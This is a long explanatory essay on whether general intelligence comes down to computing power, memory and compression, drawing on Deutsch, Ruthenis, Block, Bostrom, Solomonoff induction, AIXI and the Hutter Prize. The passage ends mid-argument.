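# Is General Intelligence Only a Matter of Computing Power, Memory and Compression?

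## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, rather than just one, such as chess. Psychologists use the term for people, while AI researchers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a machine that would match people across the full range of problems. AI researchers disagree about what such a machine needs and what would make one better than another. One answer is that a superhuman reasoner does the same thing as a human reasoner, with more computation, more memory and better compression of experience into rules that generalise. Critics reply that some problems can't be solved by adding hardware, however much is added, and that the right method can help more than any realistic increase in resources.

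### The claim in its strongest form

The argument for the claim rests on two premises. The first is that human reasoning is already general, in the sense that people can, given time, learn to follow an argument on any subject. The second is that any piece of reasoning, however brilliant, breaks down into small steps that a patient person could carry out or check. If both are true, a superhuman reasoner uses only the kinds of steps that people can also take. It outperforms them only because it takes more steps per hour, keeps more in mind at once, and has better general rules that save it work.

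"Compression" has a fairly literal meaning here. Somebody who times a thousand falling stones can store a thousand pairs of numbers, or just the rule that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. The rule takes up far less space and also applies to stones nobody has dropped yet.

Compression is an odd item to list beside computation and memory, because a company can buy processors and memory chips but not compression. Compression comes from a procedure for finding rules, and some procedures find much better rules than others. If "better compression" covers every improvement in method, the claim cannot be proven false, because any clever new method will count as better compression. To make the claim falsifiable, a defender has to add that fairly simple, known methods will find good rules once they have enough computation and data. Much of the real disagreement is about whether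 they will.

### Two questions that people run together

The threshold question is what makes a system general at all, and the comparison question is what makes one general system better than another. The two can have different answers. In reading, for example, knowing how letters map to sounds separates readers from non-readers, while vocabulary and practice explain most of the differences among readers.

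So a person can consistently answer "an algorithm" to the threshold question and "resources" to the comparison question. Thane Ruthenis comes close to this in the essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which treats generality as something a mind either has or lacks but allows equally general minds to differ in computing power and working memory. Ruthenis also lists differences that are not resources, such as how often instinct overrides deliberate thought. Evidence for a sharp threshold therefore does not refute the resource answer to the comparison question, and smooth gains from better hardware do not show that there is no threshold.

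Some researchers doubt that even humans are past the threshold. In December 2025, The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, had called human generality an illusion. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are approximate Turing machines (Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory) and can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun wrote with three others, answers that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis's claim is about what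 brains can learn in theory and LeCun's is about what people can do under real limits. Although LeCun is a prominent critic of scaling, he also explains bad human chess by a lack of resources.

### Algorithms, compute and memory

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions, such as the rules for long division. The machine is whatever carries them out, such as a phone, a data centre or a person with a pencil. The algorithm determines how many steps the job takes, while the machine determines how fast the steps go and how much it can hold. For example, one algorithm for finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million reads from the top and may need a million steps. Another opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, which takes about 20 steps. The first algorithm can still take longer than the second when it runs on a machine a thousand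 times faster.

Almost any computer can run any algorithm that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call this universality.

In AI, compute means the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute goes into making the system, and running compute goes into each use of it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that training a system to do a task takes far more compute than having it do the task once. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations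 to train and about 2 × 10¹⁴ to write a thousand-token answer. Training it would therefore take as much compute as writing about 30 billion such answers.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. In AI, "algorithm" can therefore mean the training procedure, which engineers write and which can be quite short. It can also mean the procedure the trained network follows when it adds two numbers or plans a proof, which no engineer wrote. Someone who says that AI "lacks the right algorithm" may mean either, and more compute could plausibly help a network learn the right procedure without any change to how it is trained.

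Hardware alone is not enough to match the human brain. Open Philanthropy estimates that existing machines already perform as many operations per second as the brain plausibly needs. The machines it considered range from a $10,000 chip that performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second to a billion-dollar supercomputer that performs about 4 × 10¹⁷. Open Philanthropy adds that matching the brain also takes enough memory, fast access to it, and software that might be very hard to create.

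Memory also comes in two kinds. Working memory holds what a reasoner is using at the moment, such as the digits in a sum done in the head. Stored memory holds what it has kept from the past. In a language model, the nearest equivalents are the text in front of it, which engineers call its context, and its parameters. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored the two abilities separately in *A Definition of AGI*. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 4 points out of 10 for working memory and none for storing new information over the long term. The zero makes sense because developers fix the parameters when training ends, so a conversation does not change them. A larger working memory does not automatically give a model the ability to store new information long term.

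### Computable and feasible

A problem is computable if some algorithm solves every case of it eventually. Some well-defined problems are not computable. For example, Turing proved that no algorithm, however much hardware it runs on, can tell for every possible program whether that program will ever stop.

Most problems that people care about are computable, and for those the useful question is how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The table assumes a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

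| Growth | Steps for size *n* | Time at *n* = 50 | Time at *n* = 100 | What a machine 1,000 times faster adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *n* | 50 billionths of a second | 100 billionths of a second | Problems 1,000 times larger |
| Quadratic | *n*² | 2.5 millionths of a second | 10 millionths of a second | Problems about 32 times larger |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 13 days | 40 trillion years | About 10 more units of size |

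The last column matters most for the resource view. Where the work grows linearly, the size of problem a solver can handle grows in proportion to its hardware. Where the work grows exponentially, a thousandfold increase in hardware takes the solver only from size 50 to size 60, and only a different algorithm does much better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Alan Cobham, in 1965, with the idea that this difficulty is a property of the problem itself, just as uncomputability is. If so, better algorithms can reduce the work only to some minimum.

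Computer scientists usually count a problem as feasible if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at three large tables so that no two enemies share a table. The host can check a seating plan by going through the list of enemies, but a brute-force search for a plan may have to try about 5 × 10⁴⁷ seatings.

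A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The seating problem is NP-hard. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has such an algorithm. The usual conjecture is that some do not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as often regarded as the most fundamental in the subject. These classes concern the worst cases of each size. Software quickly solves everyday cases of many NP-hard problems, so the fact that a task is NP-hard does not by itself mean that a capable reasoner cannot do it.

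### Two senses of "general intelligence"

Suppose two systems get the same mark in a mathematics exam, one after ten thousand practice problems and the other after ten million. Are they equally intelligent?

They are if intelligence means performance across many tasks, but not if it means efficiency at acquiring new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first sense when they define AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it across ten abilities. Chollet (2019) proposed the second in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly divide definitions of AGI into those about AI that can do tasks and those about AI that can learn to do them. In people, the two go together closely enough that the difference rarely matters. A strong human chess player must have been good at learning chess, since nobody is born knowing it, but a chess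 program may have got its strength from its programmers.

The answer depends partly on which sense of intelligence is used. Chollet objects to the performance sense because developers can "buy" performance with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If he is right, that sense favors the resource view. The efficiency sense counts data against a system, so a system cannot raise its score by using more data. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) goes further and compares learners as if data and computing power were unlimited, so that only the structure of their algorithms can differ. Adopting that definition rules out the resource view before any evidence is considered. This is premature, because a learner might need fewer examples if it did more computation on each one. Whether more computing power improves efficiency in this way is an empirical question.

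Either sense can be defined badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, and that an efficiency definition tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, however, summarises an argument that current language models already have general intelligence, since we credit individual people with it on much weaker evidence.

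### Three views and what they predict

The resource view holds that differences in general intelligence come down to compute, memory and how well a system compresses experience. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended a version of it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his version, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with seven factors, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at scale. Gwern's essay *Scaling Hypothesis* describes intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at enormous scale. In Scott Alexander's version, from Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), intelligence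 also depends on how cleverly the network is arranged, so method matters to some extent. The resource view predicts that many abilities will improve together as resources grow, even if the method hardly changes. It would count against the view if a thousandfold increase in resources brought no progress on some kind of problem, and a new method then solved it on the same hardware.

The core-algorithm view holds that general intelligence depends on one particular algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis holds this view, as does the researcher Steven Byrnes, who looks for the algorithm in the brain. Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and practice to learn Excel. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports a similar conviction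 among founders of new AI companies, including LeCun and David Silver, though they disagree about what is missing. Hassabis, quoted in the same article, thinks there is about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still needed. If the core-algorithm view is right, systems without the algorithm will keep needing heavy practice in each new domain, however large they grow, and a system that acquires it will improve abruptly and nearly everywhere. If scaled-up versions of today's methods came to master unfamiliar domains as readily as people do, defenders of the view could say that training had happened to produce the algorithm, but they would be conceding most of the resource view.

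According to the ensemble view, general intelligence is a large collection of narrower methods, not a single algorithm. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the mind this way in *The Society of Mind* (1986), and the economist Robin Hanson has argued for a similar picture. In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, the blogger DragonGod drew out the view's main implication, that getting better at prediction in one domain will not reliably help in others, so progress comes domain by domain. Broad transfer from narrow training would count against the view. A large enough collection might still pass a performance test, which is why *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to task-based definitions. A commenter on DragonGod's post described an intermediate case, a mind that needs special methods for each kind of task but can make new ones as required. DragonGod replied that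 improving such a mind would mostly help it learn new domains faster, but would not make it more accurate in all the old ones.

Rising test scores provide little evidence for choosing between these views. As models have grown, their training data has broadened and their methods have changed, and a bigger, more varied training set could be improving one general learner or adding to a collection of narrow skills. Comparisons that vary resources while holding the method fixed, or vary the method while holding resources fixed, provide better evidence, as do experiments that train a system in one domain and test it in a distant one.

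## Whether a mind that can compute anything can understand anything

Hassabis was relying on universality when he answered LeCun that brains can in theory learn anything computable. The physicist David Deutsch had already taken the idea much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand, so no machine or alien could be superior to them in kind. If he is right, a superhuman reasoner may be faster and have more memory than people, but it can't have thoughts that people could never understand.

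### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Brains and computers are universal, so each can run any program that the other can, given enough time and memory.
2. The hardware of two universal machines can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
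3. Tools can make up for a lack of speed or memory. Pencil and paper have done so for centuries, and computers do so now.
4. If people had such tools and still could not understand something, that thing would be inexplicable.
5. Nothing in the world is inexplicable, and to believe otherwise is to believe in the supernatural.
6. So people can understand whatever any other mind can.

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Patel asked Deutsch to defend this view. One possible objection to the second premise is that some minds might have special hardware, say for mathematical insight or for love. Deutsch replied that any part of the brain just receives and sends electrical and chemical signals. A device that computed the right signals could do the same job, and surgeons could implant it in somebody born without that part. This answer works if a computer can reproduce what neurons do.

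Patel doubted the third premise, since nobody can expand a brain's speed and memory at will. Deutsch himself accepts that people die before they have had every possible conversation, and that some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He distinguishes these limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute at all. He claims only that people have no limits of the second kind, which is a much weaker claim than "people can understand anything" appears to be.

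The fourth premise is weaker still, because "inexplicable" can mean either that something has no explanation or that it has none a human could follow. An explanation might be lawful but too long for anyone to read. Rees had in mind a world with explanations like that, and such a world contains nothing supernatural.

Being able to run a program is also different from having it. A laptop can run the world's best chess program, but it can't play chess until it has a program for it. Likewise, the first premise shows at most that a human brain with enough paper could run the thoughts of a better mind, not that people would ever come up with those thoughts. Deutsch answers that people already have the program that matters, one for creating explanations, and that a mind either has it or does not. He calls anything that has it a universal explainer, and in the book he guesses that AI will become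 one in a sudden jump from something much less powerful.

Deutsch thinks a mind becomes general by having the right algorithm, not by having more resources. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its neurons in the right way, even though it has far less memory than a person. In his view, apes lack the program, and most of a person's extra memory is idle at any given moment. Resources matter in his account only when he compares one universal explainer with another.

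### How Deutsch explains differences between people

Patel's main objection was that people differ in what they can understand. In one literacy survey, he said, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they first learned enough of the culture the subject belongs to. He attributes the difference to software, which includes what people have learned and what they care to learn, except in cases such as brain damage. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to study it, although nothing about his brain prevents him from learning it. He also cited his relatives, who soon spoke languages they had never meant to learn after they were forced to emigrate.

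Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that the real cause might be something nobody has measured. For instance, IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, which might in turn depend on some feature of appearance that twins share. This reply is weak because any correlation could have an unknown cause, and, as Patel pointed out, this cause would have to be something that researchers have missed but parents reliably respond to without knowing it.

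Deutsch did not really need the reply, though. Even if some people inherit faster brains or better memories, everyone could still understand the same things in principle, just as an old computer can run the same programs as a new one. Inherited differences count against the more practical claim that nearly anyone could learn quantum computing within a normal lifetime.

Another of his answers raises more problems for the argument. Patel asked whether some interesting problems might be insoluble. Deutsch noted that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning no proof can settle them. Even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he said, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but would still understand the law. That seems right, but it means people can understand something they cannot compute,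 so perhaps they can also compute something without understanding it. If so, being able to compute anything is not enough to be able to understand anything.

### Ruthenis's threshold

Ruthenis also starts from universality, under its technical name, Turing-completeness. Systems either have this property or lack it, and extra speed will not supply it. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing because it inherits this feature from Turing-completeness. On this account, a general mind has to meet two requirements:

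- It can build a model of any situation, however unfamiliar or abstract.
- It can plan with any model it builds, without first needing practice in the new situation.

Turing-completeness provides the first ability, and Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with the second. A mind needs both because a new model is useless to a mind that can plan only with familiar things. A mind also can't rely on a fixed stock of models. The world is bigger than any mind in it, so a mind has to work with summaries, and it can learn little about one kind of summary from the rules for another. For example, a ball doesn't behave like the particles in it, nor a market like an individual trader.

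Ruthenis illustrates the second requirement with noughts and crosses. Suppose you forgot the game completely, heard the rules again, and had an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. You would probably see that the centre square is valuable without playing a single game, even in your head. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is good.

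Commenters on the essay replied that the Turing threshold is too low to explain much. A computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing-complete. Rule 110 is also Turing-complete, though it is just a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Ordinary computers passed the threshold decades ago, and programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways, without any sudden leap to general intelligence. One commenter suggested that humans and other animals may run similar learning algorithms, and that language and culture let humans build up far better concepts for those algorithms to use.

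Ruthenis answered that culture is part of what needs explaining. If other animals could plan with newly invented concepts, more species should have developed something like early human culture. This is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that humans have some ability other animals lack or have much less of. It does not show that the ability is all-or-nothing.

The inheritance argument doesn't show that either. Even if the ability to accept any model is all-or-nothing, the ability to plan varies by degree when time is limited. Of two planners that both accept any model, one might find a good plan in a minute and the other in a century. AIXI, an idealised planner that considers every computable model of its surroundings, is an extreme case. It meets both requirements in theory, but nobody can run it.

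One commenter compared general intelligence to the sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + …, in which each term is *r* times the one before. When *r* is between 0 and 1, the sum is *a*/(1 − *r*), which equals 2*a* at *r* = 0.5, 5*a* at *r* = 0.8 and 10*a* at *r* = 0.9. The sum grows without limit at *r* = 1, but it rises steeply well before that threshold. If general intelligence works like this, Ruthenis could be right that there is a threshold, and a system could still become very capable by degrees without crossing it.

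### Finite memory and computing by hand

No brain or computer has the unlimited memory of a Turing machine, so strictly speaking none is universal, because some programs will always be too big to fit. Defenders of Deutsch reply that people can create more memory whenever they need it, for example by writing things down. They can, but each addition takes time and materials, so it matters how much of both a task needs. The Decoder reports that Hassabis made a similar concession in his exchange with LeCun, accepting that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from.

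Gwern takes the idea of extra memory to an extreme in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, where an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation. But no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. It is also unclear how the ant would come to use its notebooks well. Deutsch has an answer to this last problem, since he thinks people have the right program and ants do not. The other two problems apply to people as well.

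A person working by hand can need an enormous amount of time and paper even for a task that machines do routinely. At two operations per parameter, a language model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² operations to produce one short word. A person who did one operation per second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need about 32,000 years. A million people who divided the work perfectly would need about 12 days. A chip that does 10¹⁴ operations per second could do the arithmetic in a hundredth of a second. The person would also need the parameters on paper, and at 1,000 numbers a page and 500 pages a book, they would fill a million books.

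So a person could produce the word in principle, but nobody could use this method to keep up with a conversation, let alone with a mind that had better ideas than any human.

More years of calculation would not solve the problem of understanding. If the question and answer were in Chinese and the person with the pencil knew no Chinese, that person could do all the arithmetic correctly and still not know what the resulting word meant. The philosopher John Searle made the same point with his Chinese room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The best-known reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the person does not.

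Deutsch could accept that reply, but it would change his conclusion. A person with tools could then be part of a system that can understand anything and still understand very little. Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. But Einstein could read what he had written, see which results mattered and reason further from them. The numbers never mean anything to someone doing a language model's multiplications. Whether a tool adds to its user's understanding therefore depends on whether it produces something the user can understand.

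### Block's lookup table

The person with the pencil does a huge amount of computation and understands none of it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does almost no computation and still talks like an intelligent person. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it and types the next line from one of them. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that start with all three lines so far, and so on.

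The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. The blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against tests like Turing's.

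Some philosophers and computer scientists reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the machine might be intelligent. If a program can model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table by working out all its replies in advance, so no person would have to write them. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and anyone who grants the program a mind should grant one to the table. This is a good answer to the objection that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. It less clearly shows that the finished machine thinks, since all the thinking might have happened while the procedure was filling in the table.

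The table is also nowhere near universal, because it can only look up replies that are already in it, yet it would do as well as a person on any subject for an hour. With enough memory, a system that isn't general can pass any test of fixed length, which makes a threshold like Ruthenis's hard to detect from behaviour alone. Ruthenis accepts this, and says that a weak general mind could look just like a very large collection of narrow methods.

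No one will ever build the table, however. If the judge's first message is 100 words long and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible first messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that holds such a conversation must therefore produce its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek from the late 1990s to require that a program taking the Turing test be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world.

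### Speed and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes kinds of superhuman minds, two of which matter for Deutsch's argument. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a person does, but faster. Bostrom expects digital minds to have components ten million times faster than neurons. A human-like mind sped up that much would do a year's thinking in about three seconds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at the work they can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

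In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define the term as a mind at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The definition doesn't specify what the qualitative difference is. One candidate is better algorithms. Suppose two people have to multiply 4,726,318 by 5,281,947, but one knows only how to add and the other knows long multiplication. The first can add 4,726,318 to itself more than five million times, while the second needs 49 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Both can multiply any two whole numbers, but the first would have to work hundreds of thousands of times faster to finish at the same time.

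Universality therefore rules out one kind of superior quality, the ability to perform computations that people could not perform even with unlimited time and paper, but it does not remove the distinction between speed and quality. This is consistent with Bostrom's account. He says that different kinds of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks they are good at, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

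Deutsch would add that people can learn the better method, as schoolchildren learn long multiplication. That works when the method is small enough. But a trained language model's method may be spread over hundreds of billions of parameters, which nobody can learn, even though each multiplication involved is easy. If a better mind's advantage were like that, people could own and run the machine and check some of its results without ever thinking the way it does.

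Deutsch's optimism is most plausible where a short explanation exists. No one can picture a cube in 16 dimensions, but its corners are easy to count. Each corner is at one end or the other in every dimension, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This short rule replaces the picture, and whoever learns it can understand it without needing a library of notebooks. How much people could understand of a better mind's knowledge would depend on how much of it has explanations that short, and universality doesn't settle that.

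## Compression as a theory of intelligence

The rule for counting the corners of a 16-dimensional cube is useful because it is far shorter than a list of the corners. Some researchers think that intelligence consists mostly of finding such short descriptions. In *Information compression, intelligence, computing, and mathematics*, Wolff (2015) traces this idea back to William of Ockham's preference for simple explanations. Wolff also finds compression in perception, since the eyes send the brain two nearly identical pictures and people see only one. The mathematical version of the theory states the resource view most exactly, because it defines an ideal reasoner in a few lines. Critics reply that this definition leaves out most of what makes reasoning hard.

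### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Suppose Ann has a record of whether each day in her town was wet or dry, and wants to send it to Bob in as few bits (0s and 1s) as possible. If neither of them knows anything about the weather, she needs one bit per day. If both have the same forecasting program, she can do better by giving likely weather a short code and unlikely weather a long one. The best code for an outcome with predicted probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. So a day takes 1 bit if the program gave the actual weather a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9, and about 3.3 bits if it gave 0.1.

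Ann can't send 0.15 of a bit, so she encodes many days together with a method called arithmetic coding. She starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast. If the forecast is 90% dry, dry weather gets the numbers from 0 to 0.9 and wet weather gets the rest. After a dry day, she keeps the range from 0 to 0.9 and divides it in the same way for the next day. Three dry days leave the range from 0 to 0.729. At the end, she sends Bob one number from the remaining range. Bob runs the same forecasts and recovers each day's weather by checking which part of the range contains the number.

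The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities that the program gave to the actual weather. Picking out a number in a range of width *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits, so better forecasts leave a wider range and a shorter message. Over 100 days, of which 90 are dry, a program that always forecasts a 90% chance of dry weather cuts the message from the 100 bits needed without forecasts to about 47. A program that always forecasts 99% is overconfident and needs about 68 bits, because each wet day then takes 6.6 bits.

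A compressor can also be used to make predictions. Anyone with a compressor can add "dry" to the end of one copy of the record and "wet" to the end of another, then compress both. If the dry version is three bits shorter, the compressor in effect assigns dry weather eight (2³) times the probability of wet weather.

### Shortest descriptions

If Bob doesn't already have the forecasting program, Ann has to send that too. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is therefore the one that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a guide for people entering a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, explains why both lengths matter. A model that contains the whole record reduces the encoded data to zero length but is as long as the record, while one that treats all outcomes as equally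 likely is tiny but doesn't shorten the data. The best model lies between these extremes and also gives the best predictions of new data.

People apply a similar principle in intelligence tests. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a test that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule 2*k*. But the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well, and its next number is 58. The answer 10 is better only because its rule is simpler.

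Kolmogorov complexity extends this idea to every possible program. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The first million digits of π look random but also have low complexity, since a short program can compute them. A long series of coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs to produce the rest. Compression can only lead to intelligence in a world with a lot of regularity, which ours seems to have.

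The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. This dependence is limited because any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. Changing the machine therefore adds at most the length of the translator to the complexity of any string.

A more serious difficulty is that no algorithm can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*. A search can find shorter and shorter programs that output *x*, but proving that one is the shortest requires ruling out every program shorter than it. Some of those programs run forever, and no algorithm can always tell which.

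### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned these ideas into a method of prediction. The method keeps every program whose output matches the data so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs matched, a 20-bit program that outputs a 1 next and a 25-bit program that outputs a 0, the first would have 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the second. The method would then give a 1 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

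This predictor is optimal in the sense that it learns any computable pattern with few mistakes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues this from the link between prediction and compression. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor could encode the entire sequence in at most 1,000 bits, even if the sequence never ends. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of a half or less, encoding it uses up at least one of the 1,000 bits, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

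When outcomes depend partly on chance, no predictor can avoid mistakes, but Solomonoff's makes few more than one that uses the true odds. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could compute those odds, and a predictor using them would still make a million mistakes. By Hutter's formula, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 54,000 more on average, or 5%. By the time the predictor using the true odds has made 100 million mistakes, the difference is at most about 0.5%.

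These guarantees limit the number of observations that the predictor needs. They place no limit on the computation behind each prediction, which is infinite.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, also acts. It takes an action, receives an observation and a reward (a number), and repeats the cycle. In each cycle it goes through four steps:

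1. It collects every program that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have responded to its past actions with the observations and rewards it actually received.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, as Solomonoff's method does.
3. It works out the total reward that every possible plan would earn in each of these environments, up to some future date. A plan can include different responses to different observations.
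4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same mathematics into a definition of intelligence. In words, the definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* describes as among the closest to a consensus. As a formula, it is:

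Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all computable environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes success in simple environments count for more than success in complicated ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is only one environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

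Legg and Hutter also compare some very simple agents. The first keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. It scores higher than Deep Blue on their measure of intelligence, but it can't discover that a game rewards alternating between two moves, because it doesn't remember its last move. A second agent has a longer memory and can discover this. A third also looks two steps ahead, so it learns to climb a playground slide, even though it gets no reward until it slides down. Each successive agent adds memory or computation to the same basic method and scores higher than the one before. The resource view predicts this, but these agents are too simple to provide much evidence for it.

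The formula ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by saying that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The formula does reward fast learning, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns, but the score doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a lookup table of AIXI's first moves can score almost as well as AIXI if distant rewards count for little. Block's machine would therefore be highly intelligent by this measure, at least if its table covered enough environments.

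### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize measures file size because nobody can compute an agent's Legg-Hutter score exactly. It is a €500,000 fund for people who beat the record for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any text. A program that predicts the next word well has to draw on grammar, facts and some reasoning. The Hutter Prize guide illustrates this with a passage about web pages that has twelve words missing. A reader who knows English can fill some of the gaps, but others require knowledge of markup languages. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because entrants could otherwise hide the text inside it.

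According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the contest's file to a record 110.8 million bytes in September 2024, about a ninth of its original size but only 5% smaller than the 2019 baseline. The rules allow less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of running time. Gwern's essay *hutter prize* calls the contest "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", because the interesting progress in prediction has come from far larger models trained on far more text.

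The contest's history partly supports Gwern. A trained neural network can take up more space than the file it compresses, but an untrained one needs only a short program, which can learn the text as it decompresses it. According to the guide, large transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, have produced the smallest files this way but are too slow to qualify. So a fairly short learning program with a lot of computation compressed the text further than the elaborate programs that win the prize. This is some evidence for the resource view, though the transformers also used a different method. Later experiments on language models have tested whether better compressors also reason better, which the contest results don't show.

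### The argument for the resource view

AIXI seems to support the resource view through an argument like this:

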